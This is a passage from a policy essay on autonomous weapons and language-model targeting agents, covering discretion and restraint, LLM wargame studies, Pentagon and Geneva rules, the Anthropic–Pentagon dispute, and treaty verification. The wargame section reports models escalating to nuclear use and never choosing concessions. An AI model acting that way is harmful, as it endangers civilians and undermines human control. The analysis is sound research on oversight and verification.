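English law is also more flexible than the argument suggests. Lieblich cites *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, in which a ministry refused grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had bought a huge number of gas cylinders at about £20 each. The judges let the ministry keep its rule because it had been willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By analogy, an army could let the agent follow a general rule if unusual facts could still reach someone able to stop an attack. But a truck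 driver cannot apply for an exception, so the army would have to look for those facts itself.

Critics also object that soldiers don't have this much discretion. Orders exist so that the people who receive them don't have to decide the matter again, and soldiers must normally obey unless the order is clearly unlawful. Lieblich can reply that somebody in the chain of command still has to keep the decision open. But then the duty belongs to the army as a whole and need not fall on whoever fires.

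Lieblich's argument is about weapons with "pre-programmed algorithms", so it may not fully apply to language-model agents. He limits his conclusion to machines that cannot exercise true discretion, which he thinks requires reflecting on one's own thinking. An agent that revises its plan when a funeral procession appears is not following a fixed rule. If it does this well, it addresses much of the concern about the quality of decisions. Whether it also gives the people in the procession the respect they are due depends on the unresolved arguments about dignity.

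If Lieblich is right, the man with the trousers could demand that someone consider his case, for example by checking whether he was trying to surrender. But the duty to exercise discretion doesn't include a duty to be merciful. Nobody can claim mercy as a right, so Orwell would have wronged no one under the law by shooting. A rule can require an officer to look at each target, but requiring mercy would turn it into an ordinary prohibition.

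### Fear, revenge and unequal mercy

Soldiers who can choose to show more restraint than the law requires can also choose to break the law. Heller argues that anyone who counts the soldiers who showed compassion must also count those who deliberately killed civilians. The 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq suggests that lesser abuses are not rare.

Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this objection by relying on choice rather than compassion. The problem remains, because a soldier who shoots a prisoner out of hatred has also departed from his script.

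If the officer in the town has only a veto, she can spare a lawful target but can't add the house of someone she hates. Revenge could still affect the campaign through the orders the agent receives, but not through her decision.

Even a veto can be unfair, because an officer may pity drivers who look like her brother but not drivers of another religion. Mercy can also endanger other people. Orwell thought the man was probably carrying a message to an officer, and the girl with the goats was helping the Taliban find Scharre's team. If fighters had killed one of the soldiers, his family might have thought the team's restraint indefensible. Declining an attack can therefore lead to deaths as well as save lives, though this doesn't mean that the soldiers should have shot a child.

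### Restraint written into orders

Armies can order troops to show more restraint than the law requires, rather than leave it to individual soldiers. They do this through rules of engagement, which are orders about when troops may use force.

In May 2009, American aircraft supporting a battle in Farah province, Afghanistan, killed at least 26 civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009) reports that the military's investigation found the strikes lawful but recommended tactics that prioritized avoiding civilian casualties. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command of the NATO-led force in June, issued a directive in July restricting air strikes on homes.

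*Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009) gives the example of Taliban fighters taking cover in a residential compound. Troops could break off the fight and wait for them instead of calling in aircraft. Foreign troops could not enter or fire on a mosque except in self-defence. McChrystal's reason was strategic. He thought the force could win battles and still lose the war if killing civilians turned Afghans against it.

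The ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force* reports many fewer civilian casualties after commanders changed their tactics and training in line with the directive. Because these changes happened at the same time, the figures don't show how much the restrictions on air strikes contributed to the drop.

An army could give an agent similar rules, such as never to nominate a child or a vehicle parked beside a house. The agent would not break them out of fear or anger, though a language model might misinterpret them. Commanders may legally set stricter limits on force than the law does, which is a good reply to the claim that machines must use all the force the law allows.

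But written rules protect only the people their drafters thought of, and no rule of engagement mentions men holding up their trousers. McChrystal's officials said they had kept the directive general because nobody could foresee every situation, and a general directive needs someone to interpret it.

Orders can also limit restraint. When McChrystal's successor, David Petraeus, updated the directive in 2010, he told subordinate commanders not to restrict its guidance further without his approval, according to an extract published by the US military's media service, DVIDS. An individual soldier could still hold fire, but an agent that follows only its orders would not have that option.

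### Counting the attacks that soldiers decline

An outcome-based standard could include restraint if someone measured it. The simplest measure is the share of lawful attacks declined:

restraint rate = lawful attacks declined / lawful attacks possible.

In the example with the sleeping drivers, the staff declined to attack 10 of the 58 army trucks they could lawfully have attacked, a restraint rate of about 17%. The agent's rate was zero. A regulator could require the agent to match the staff's rate.

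The rate is easy to calculate in an invented town but hard in a war. Soldiers seldom report the enemies they spared, and an army would need a record of every lawful target they noticed. It would also need to know why they held fire, because a drone that doesn't fire at a truck when its faulty camera doesn't detect it isn't showing restraint.

A quota also fails to specify whom to spare. The agent could reach 17% by letting trucks full of rockets through while killing the sleeping drivers. A better test would use cases on which experienced officers largely agree, such as the girl with the goats, and check whether the agent holds fire when they would. But the army could write any case officers agree on into the rules of engagement, so the test would be most useful for checking whether an agent extends those rules sensibly to unlisted cases.

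### Language models in wargames

The closest evidence on machine restraint comes from wargames in which language models play national leaders. These games test whether a model refrains from escalating a conflict, which is different from sparing an individual.

The first studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Each simulation had eight invented countries, all run by the same model. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

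*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a two-move crisis between the United States and China. Models and people agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or asked them directly what the team would do. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds and preferences, so they were a poor substitute for a particular group of officers.

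*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reported that two simple, non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation in an earlier study's wargame. This result supports the view that an army can instruct a model to show restraint, much as McChrystal instructed his troops.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, a total of 329 turns, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Counting both sides when a model played itself, each model played 14 times. The table shows how often each one reached three levels of escalation:

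| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates how often GPT-5.2 chose to start an all-out war. Both of its cases occurred because the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in its single case.

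Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest option they chose was to return to the starting position, which they did in 6.9% of moves.

GPT-5.2's restraint also depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 1 of 6 appearances without a deadline and in all 8 with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, a regulator who had seen only the games without deadlines would have badly misjudged the model. An army that measures an agent's restraint should include tests in which time is short and the agent's side is losing.

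GPT-5.2 also lost all four of its games without a deadline against other models, because its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. An army that chose models by win rate would have rejected the restrained version.

These results cannot show what a model would do in a real crisis. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model may treat the task as a game to win. The percentages are rough because each model appeared only 14 times. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but no people played his game for comparison, and people may also be quicker to use imaginary nuclear weapons than real ones. The player's role also matters, because a model acting as a head of state has a reputation to defend, unlike an agent that nominates trucks as targets.

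None of these wargames tested the kind of restraint that Orwell showed. Researchers could test for it by showing officers and agents the same footage of lawful targets, including sleeping drivers and child scouts, both with and without a deadline. They could then compare which targets each declined to attack.

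## How current rules and contracts combine the two standards

Governments and companies have had to write rules for military AI while these arguments remain unsettled. Most of their texts appear to combine the two standards, but a clause about human judgment may be a requirement in its own right or only a way to reduce unlawful attacks. One test is to suppose that the agent in the town improves from 2 wrong nominations in 100 to 2 in 100,000. If the clause would still restrict the agent, it is procedural, meaning that it requires human judgment regardless of the agent's reliability.

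### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version dates from January 2023 and was the first major update since 2012, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023). Scharre led the group that drafted the original. The directive's central clause concerns "appropriate levels of human judgment" (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09*, 2023).

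This rule governs the weapon's design, which must allow commanders and operators to exercise judgment, but the clause does not specify who must judge what, or when. A separate clause requires the people who authorise or operate the weapon to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

The testing requirement is a sub-paragraph of the clause on judgment. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon realistically until they have "sufficient confidence" that it will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also keep to the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Placing this requirement under judgment makes sense, since a commander can hardly exercise judgment about a weapon whose behaviour she can't predict. But the directive sets no error rate, and the Department of Defense's summary asks for "appropriate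 performance", which is as vague as "appropriate levels" of judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the update failed to clear up the 2012 version's ambiguity about judgment.

The directive allows weapons to select and engage targets without a person approving each attack, though such weapons usually need a special review by senior officials first. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The practice described is stricter than the directive requires, so the Pentagon could abandon it without amending the directive. Its targeting doctrine of April 2026 already suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", though it also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

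The agent linked to a drone, with 2 errors in 100,000, could probably pass if a commander could judge where and when to use it. The directive would still exclude an equally accurate weapon that didn't allow commanders to make that judgment. Its procedural part therefore adds a modest constraint, closer to the deployment reading of the law than to the per-attack reading.

The directive also excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It probably doesn't cover an agent that drafts plans, and it may not cover one that nominates targets, depending on whether that agent counts as part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing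 definitions. If the Pentagon adopted the CSIS proposal, both halves of the standard would apply to the stage where, according to Davidovic, agents displace human judgment most.

### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. As of late November, the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

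The memorandum leans towards the performance standard. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". It sets no acceptable failure rate, but orders officials to propose standard testing methods within 120 days.

Controllability means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A supervisor could do both with a screen and an off switch, without judging any of the targets. The memorandum refers to the chain of command and makes commanders accountable for the lawful use of AI, but it does not use the phrase "human judgment." If a general orders an agent to attack vehicles, the attack follows the chain of command even if no person looks at any of the vehicles.

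None of this repeals the directive's clause on judgment, which is compatible with the memorandum. But an update to the directive could weaken either half of the hybrid standard. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon would do to limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgment (Gallego, 2026).

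### The Geneva draft

The GGE on LAWS spent three years working on elements of a possible international instrument. Its draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It covers a weapon even if a person set the parameters of its targets. The town's agent therefore falls under the draft when it controls a drone, but not when an officer decides on each of its nominations.

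| Clause | Content | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| III.1 | Bans using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with the law | Mostly outcome-based |
| III.2 | Bans use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Mostly outcome-based |
| III.6 | Calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure compliance | Procedural in form, outcome-based in purpose |
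| III.7A | Asks that a human assess the legal obligations | Procedural |
| III.7B and E | Ask for limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks | Limits set beforehand, which can serve either standard |
| III.7C | Asks that the system not significantly change its mission without human intervention | Procedural |
| IV.4A | Asks for testing, including realistic simulations | Evidence for an outcome-based standard |

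Clause III.2 requires knowledge of a system's errors more than it requires a low error rate. A commander who knows that 2 in every 100 nominations will be wrong has anticipated that effect, and so has one who knows that 30 will be. Only the clause's reference to existing law rules out the system with 30 errors. The clause is more useful against an agent whose errors come all at once, because a commander who can't predict when they will come can't limit the harm, however low the average error rate. Better testing and tighter safeguards could satisfy the clause.

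Clause III.6 is harder to classify because it can support either standard. Under the clause, human judgment and control are "needed" "to ensure" that the weapon's use and effects comply with the law. A government with an agent that makes 2 errors in 100,000 could argue that testing now ensures compliance and that the appropriate amount of judgment in this context is very small. A government that wants a person to consider each target could cite the same clause, since "needed" sounds like a requirement that would remain however much agents improved.

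Clause III.7C matters most for language-model agents, which revise their own sub-goals. An agent sent to attack army trucks on the northern road could not decide by itself to also search the southern road. It is less clear whether "mission parameters" include the level of confidence at which the agent attacks. If they do, the agent would have to consult someone before lowering that level because trees are casting shade. If they don't, it could change much of what determines its targets while formally keeping to its mission.

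The draft's provisions also differ in force. The first two clauses in the table are prohibitions, and they concern the weapon's effects and its capacity to comply with the law. The measures in III.7 and the testing in IV.4, which include the most specific demands on people, are recommendations that states "should" follow.

### From the draft to the Review Conference

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, one day after the last revised draft listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised it for governments the following week, according to the UN transcript. The report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. Its risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. The final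 text therefore kept both standards and the link between human judgment and compliance that makes clause III.6 ambiguous.

But the text was weaker than some governments wanted. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Austria still wanted to use the agreed elements as the basis for negotiating a protocol.

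The United States proposed the phrase "good faith human judgement and care", which concerns a person's honesty and effort. The phrase leaves out "control", which implies power over what the weapon does. A commander might read the agent's test results carefully, honestly conclude that it will attack only army trucks, and launch it with no way to call it back. She has arguably shown good faith and care, but she no longer controls the weapon. The American wording would therefore fit a weapon that operates alone after launch more easily than the December draft would. That draft asks states to ensure that they can deactivate a weapon in time or that it can disable itself.

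The convention's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with the agreed elements. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Talks ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so any of the three could have blocked a decision.

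Governments agreed to two more years of work. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president says the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend whether the result should be binding. Until states agree on that, the elements add no duties to existing law.

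### What the Red Cross wants

The ICRC regretted the outcome and called for a binding instrument that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict all other autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the ICRC thinks the difficulty of predicting and limiting these weapons' effects makes it harder to comply with the law, especially the rules that protect civilians.

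The ban on unpredictable weapons resembles clause III.2, and it could cease to apply to an agent that became more predictable. The ban on targeting people would apply however few mistakes the weapon made. If the linked agent in the town picked out individual fighters by their faces or phones, it would be banned whether it made 2 errors in 100 or 2 in 100,000. If it attacked army trucks, it would instead face the restrictions on weapons aimed at objects, even though each truck has a driver. The December draft contains a weaker version of the ban on targeting people, under which states should restrict autonomous weapons to military objects but would not have to.

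A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not require a human to judge each attack. A person could still use an autonomous weapon against an empty radar station without looking at the station first. The ban also would not protect people whom an officer attacks on an agent's advice, because a system does not count as an autonomous weapon if an officer approves each target.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

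Companies that sell language models to armed forces can write their own limits into contracts. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

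Anthropic's main reason was outcome-based. In a public statement in February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, but said they would need oversight and safeguards that did not yet exist. He did not claim that a machine must never decide to kill, so his argument would no longer support a ban if Claude became reliable enough and the safeguards existed. A ban written into the contract would still stay in force until the two sides changed it. Amodei also did not specify how reliable the models would need to be.

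OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon reportedly bars the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law or policy requires human control. The clause leaves the procedure to those other texts, which require little, so it is less procedural than it looks. Directive 3000.09 requires room for "human judgment" but does not call this "human control", the term used in the clause. States also disagree about whether the law of war requires a person to judge each attack. The Pentagon could therefore argue that the clause already permits a weapon that has passed the directive's review.

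The wordings respond differently to a better model and to a weaker policy:

| Wording | The model becomes far more reliable, but the rules stay the same | Policy stops requiring human control, but the model stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on fully autonomous weapons, as Anthropic wanted | Still bars the use, though the main argument for the ban has gone | Still bars the use |
| OpenAI's reported clause | Bars the use only where law or policy requires human control, as before | Permits the use unless the law requires human control |
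| Any lawful use, as Hegseth wanted | Permits the use if it is lawful | Permits the use if it is lawful |

The entry for OpenAI's clause after a policy change assumes that the contract refers to policy at the time of use. If the contract refers to the policy in force when the parties signed, an update to the directive would not loosen the clause. Neither company's wording contains a measured threshold, so a test result alone would not change what the Pentagon may do under either version.

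The dispute with Anthropic soon moved from reliability to who controls the software. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries, and began removing Claude from its work. Anthropic sued, and in the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. A separate case in Washington concerned another rule the Pentagon had used. The federal appeals court there ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

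The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Anthropic acknowledged building restrictions into Claude that stop it doing certain tasks, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use such restrictions to block work the contract allowed. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". That reasoning doesn't settle whether Claude is reliable enough for weapons, or whether a person must make the decision to fire them.

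The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic disagreed with the decision and was considering a further appeal.

The June memorandum makes insisting on such limits riskier for any supplier. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, although agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is somewhat narrower. One policy bars companies from being able to disable a system that troops depend on or prevent its use. A model trained to refuse certain tasks seems to conflict with that policy. A written promise by the army not to use a model in certain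 ways conflicts with it less clearly, because the software would still work if the army broke the promise.

### Nuclear weapons

American commitments on nuclear weapons are much closer to a purely procedural requirement. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use them. A US law passed the next month states, as national policy, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out the president's nuclear decisions.

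None of these commitments has an exception for a system that performs well. People who judge weapons only by results can also support the commitments, because there is no record of nuclear decisions from which to calculate an error rate, and a single error could kill millions.

The 2022 review's commitment covers more than the statement by Biden and Xi. Suppose an agent combines satellite and radar data and reports that missiles are on their way. The review requires human involvement in informing the president as well as in executing the order, so a person would have to help assess the warning. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. An agent could produce the entire assessment without breaching the statement, as long as a president gave the order, even if he had only minutes to decide and no evidence except the agent's report.

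## Which commitments other states could check

Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but neither gained a way to see how the other's government would make the decision. Other states also have no way to check most promises about military AI. A state that keeps officers in its targeting process, or holds its software to a strict error rate, may put itself at a disadvantage if its rival only pretends to do so.

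### What a rival could see in the town

Suppose the army in the invented town uses the agent to find targets for armed drones and makes three promises. First, an officer will approve each attack. Second, at most 2 in 100 vehicles attacked will be civilian. Third, the drones will attack only military trucks on the northern road between two and four in the morning, and no more than 20 a night. A rival state watches by satellite, and residents post photographs of the wrecks.

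Other states would see almost no outward sign of whether the first promise was being kept. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, point out that a drone that tracks targets but waits for a person's approval may need only a changed software setting to attack without it. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject software inspections as too intrusive. Even if inspectors found the approval step, the army could upload software without it soon after they left.

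Speed would expose the army only in extreme cases. Altmann's examples are reactions that seem too fast for a person, and swarms that split into more groups than a realistic number of operators could control. Ten officers who each approve a target every 20 seconds get through 1,800 an hour, so an army that attacks 50 vehicles a week could stop having officers approve targets without its rival noticing anything unusual.

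To check the second promise, the rival would need to know how many vehicles the drones attacked and what each one was. Outsiders and the coalition disputed this kind of count in northern Iraq. The army could publish its test results, but it chose the footage and the time of day, and it could leave out the tests that went badly.

The third promise is easier to check. A satellite can locate a strike on the southern road, a photograph can show that it happened at noon, and residents can count 35 wrecks after one night. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) recommends limits of this kind on targets, area and duration, although its aim is to make weapons more predictable. It also suggests keeping civilians out of the area where a weapon operates, which might require fences or guards that outsiders could see too.

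However, if the limits cover only attacks the agent controls, the army could claim that a pilot carried out the noon strike, and the rival couldn't disprove it. The rival can check the limits properly only if they cover every attack by a recognisable type of weapon, whoever controls it. Gubrud and Altmann think a ban on all armed vehicles without crews would be straightforward to verify, because inspectors could see that a vehicle has no room for a crew. A rule based on visible features is easier to check, but it also forbids more of what armies want to keep. Altmann notes that about 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon.

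Some physical limits offer a compromise that other states could check. A drone whose tank holds only enough fuel for five minutes of flight cannot search a town for two hours, and an inspector can measure the tank.

### A failure rate in a treaty

States have already written a maximum failure rate into a weapons treaty. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), which regulates landmines, belongs to the same UN convention as the GGE's talks on autonomous weapons. It requires anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves, and no more than 10% may fail to do so within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 of all the mines scattered still works after 120 days.

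These are design standards. A state must ensure that its mines are "designed and constructed" to meet the limits, so a field with too many live mines is evidence of a breach but doesn't prove one. The protocol provides for annual reports and consultations but not inspections. It also let states defer compliance for up to nine years for mines they had already produced.

Other parts of the protocol give outsiders more information. Newly produced mines must carry their country of origin, production date and a serial or lot number. An army that scatters mines must record their number, type and estimated area, when it laid them, and when they should self-destruct. After the fighting it must share the records for areas it no longer controls, although it may withhold them from the enemy while either side's troops are on the other's territory. A clearance team can count the mines that failed, but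 it needs these records to know how many the army laid and calculate a failure rate.

Such a rate is hard to check. In 2020 the US Department of Defense claimed that an American mine had only a 6 in 1 million chance of still being active after its set period. To confirm this by testing whole mines, it would need about 500,000 trials without a failure. It could instead test the mine's two safety mechanisms separately, as engineers do with duplicated pumps, but only if nothing makes both fail together. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out that the US last produced these mines in 1997, and calls their failure rates "unpredictable and often unknown".

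In December 2025, the Department of War (2025), as the Defense Department now calls itself, issued interim rules that still require all US landmines to self-destruct within 30 days. Other states would struggle to check this commitment, and the rules leave the armed forces to monitor the reliability of their own stocks. The rules also removed all express geographic limits on using these mines, the commitment that other states could have checked most easily.

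In March 2026, Iranian state media published photographs of what three independent experts identified as American anti-vehicle mines, according to CBS News. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2026) noted that a square fitting on one mine showed it came from an air-dropped cluster bomb. CBS could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked the Pentagon whether it had used the mines, what criteria governed the decision, and how it reduced the risk from mines that failed. Outsiders could use the photographs to identify the weapon and its location, but not its failure rate or the procedure behind its use. The protocol's percentages would not have applied anyway, because they cover only anti-personnel mines.

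### One per cent or none

Cluster munitions allow a comparison between a reliability rule and a ban. They open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets, and those that fail to explode can kill people for decades. In 2008, the Pentagon decided that from 2019 it would use only cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. The same year, a group of states led by Norway, frustrated with slow talks under the UN convention, agreed on a treaty that bans most of these weapons.

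The American rule never took full effect. It would have removed all but a tiny fraction of the active stockpile, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017). The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) describes the rule as one nobody could waive, but the Pentagon reversed it in November 2017, a year before the deadline. Commanders may now use the older weapons in extreme situations, and there is no deadline for replacing them. New purchases must meet the 1% standard or have features that reduce the danger from duds.

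People also disagree about how often the bomblets fail to explode. The Congressional Research Service reports that some manufacturers claim 2% to 5%, while clearance specialists often find 10% to 30%. Soft ground, trees and age make failures more likely. When Israel used American cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006, about 40% failed, according to UN figures that Responsible Statecraft cites. Of 10,000 bomblets, a 1% failure rate leaves 100 unexploded on the ground, and a 40% rate leaves 4,000.

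Even American legislators, who vote on the Pentagon's budget, have trouble getting the figures, so a rival state can hardly expect to learn more. In March 2026, Jacobs, Houlahan and three other members of Congress asked for the failure rate of new shells from an Israeli manufacturer and the test conditions behind it (Jacobs and Houlahan, 2026, *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on Cluster Munitions Purchase*).

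The Convention on Cluster Munitions does not depend on a failure rate. It exempts some weapons that can detect and attack a single target, but an engineer can look for those features by taking a weapon apart. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since states adopted the treaty. One bomblet traced to a member's forces would be enough to confirm use, but proving a breach of the 1% limit on duds would require counting the duds and knowing how many bomblets were fired.

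The ban's record is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because many states that expected to need cluster munitions never joined. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and all five are outside the treaty. Lithuania left in March 2025. Use can also be hard to confirm. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that the treaty's monitors could not verify allegations that Israel or the US had used cluster munitions in Iran. The comparison does show that outsiders can more easily tell whether a state has kept a ban than whether it has kept a reliability rule, but it doesn't prove that bans restrain armies better.

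Other states would find the agent's error rate even harder to check than a cluster munition's dud rate. An unexploded bomblet stays where it fell, and everyone agrees that it failed. If the agent attacks a van, the army can insist that the van was carrying ammunition, which makes it hard for other states to establish that the attack was an error.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann's main proposal is to check human approval after the event. It relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The system would work as follows:

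1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and commander.
2. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, stores a hash of the recording and the time of the command.
3. The station sends this code to a second glass box on the drone, which separately records when the drone fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes on regular visits, while the state keeps the recordings.
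5. Months later, the inspectors request the recording of a particular attack and check that it still produces the same code.

The codes would not match if the army had edited the recording, and the times would show whether the drone had fired before the command. Altmann suggests checking some attacks at random. If the army secretly skipped approval in 5% of its attacks and could not fake the records, inspectors who requested 50 recordings would have a 92% chance of finding at least one violation. If it skipped approval in only 1%, their chance would be about 40%.

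The records would be better evidence of approval than of judgment, because an officer who pressed a button for every vehicle would still produce a perfect set of codes. But the records, unlike a signature, would also let inspectors see that he spent 20 seconds on each vehicle and never opened the footage. Inspectors would need longer recordings than Gubrud and Altmann propose, because those cover only the moments around the command, and the agent may have selected the evidence hours earlier.

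Gubrud and Altmann also want standards for the operator's controls. Where several targets are possible, the operator would have to take one unmistakable action to select a target and another to fire. Inspectors could test a console at a base to see whether it required both actions, though the army could change the software later. The commander would also need enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on a machine to assess or process the raw data. That standard would prevent agents from doing most intelligence fusion, so states that want agents for this purpose would probably reject it.

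The method depends on what states agree to reveal. Gubrud and Altmann assume states will accept inspections that are cheap and disclose little. Altmann adds that armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks, but he does not know whether they will release the originals. A delay of months makes old tactics less sensitive, but it does less to conceal the quality of a camera the army still uses. An army could also claim that the enemy had destroyed the recordings. Altmann says researchers still need to study possible ways of cheating systematically.

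Other states could also miss undeclared weapons. Gubrud and Altmann expect the large trials that powerful autonomous weapons require to be hard to conceal. That is plausible for a drone swarm, since testing one means flying it. It is less plausible for an agent that nominates vehicles as targets, because its developers can test it on recorded footage inside an ordinary data centre. An agent that only drafts plans doesn't fire a weapon, so there would be none to fit with a glass box.

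### Tests by outsiders

A neutral laboratory could check an error rate by testing the agent on cases that the army had never seen. The result would be more credible than the army's own figure. Inspectors could later use a hash of the agent's files to check whether the army was still using the version that passed. They would need access to the army's computers, and the hash would have to cover the agent's instructions and stored memory.

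The army would have good reasons to refuse the laboratory's test. The laboratory would need the agent and realistic footage, which might reveal what the army's sensors can detect. If the published results showed more errors at dusk, the enemy would know when to disguise its trucks. Issuing only a pass certificate would hide that weakness, but other states would have to trust the laboratory's choice of cases.

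Proposals for verifying AI agreements in general often focus on the specialised chips that companies need in large numbers to train advanced models. Large stocks of chips are hard to hide, so monitoring them might help check a limit on training. Monitoring chips would reveal little in the case of the town, because the army could run the agent on the same chips with or without an officer's approval.

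| Commitment | What outsiders could see unaided | What a fuller check would need | What might still stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Almost nothing, unless the attacks are too fast for people | Sealed records and inspections | Whether the person exercised judgment |
| At most 2 in 100 attacked vehicles are civilian | Some of the wrecks and victims | Independent tests, a full list of attacks and investigators on the ground | Errors in conditions nobody tested |
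| Limits on area, hours, targets and number of attacks | Where and when strikes happen, and roughly how many | A way to tell the agent's attacks from a pilot's | Why the agent chose each target |
| Ban on a recognisable type of weapon | The weapon or its remains | Inspections of bases and factories | Stocks that nobody has used |

### Promises that nobody can check

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", in a passage Altmann quotes. Arms control may still be useful without verification. Gubrud and Altmann observe that states regularly respect some bans that have no compliance measures, such as those on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers. Altmann adds that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext when they did not want to oppose arms control openly.

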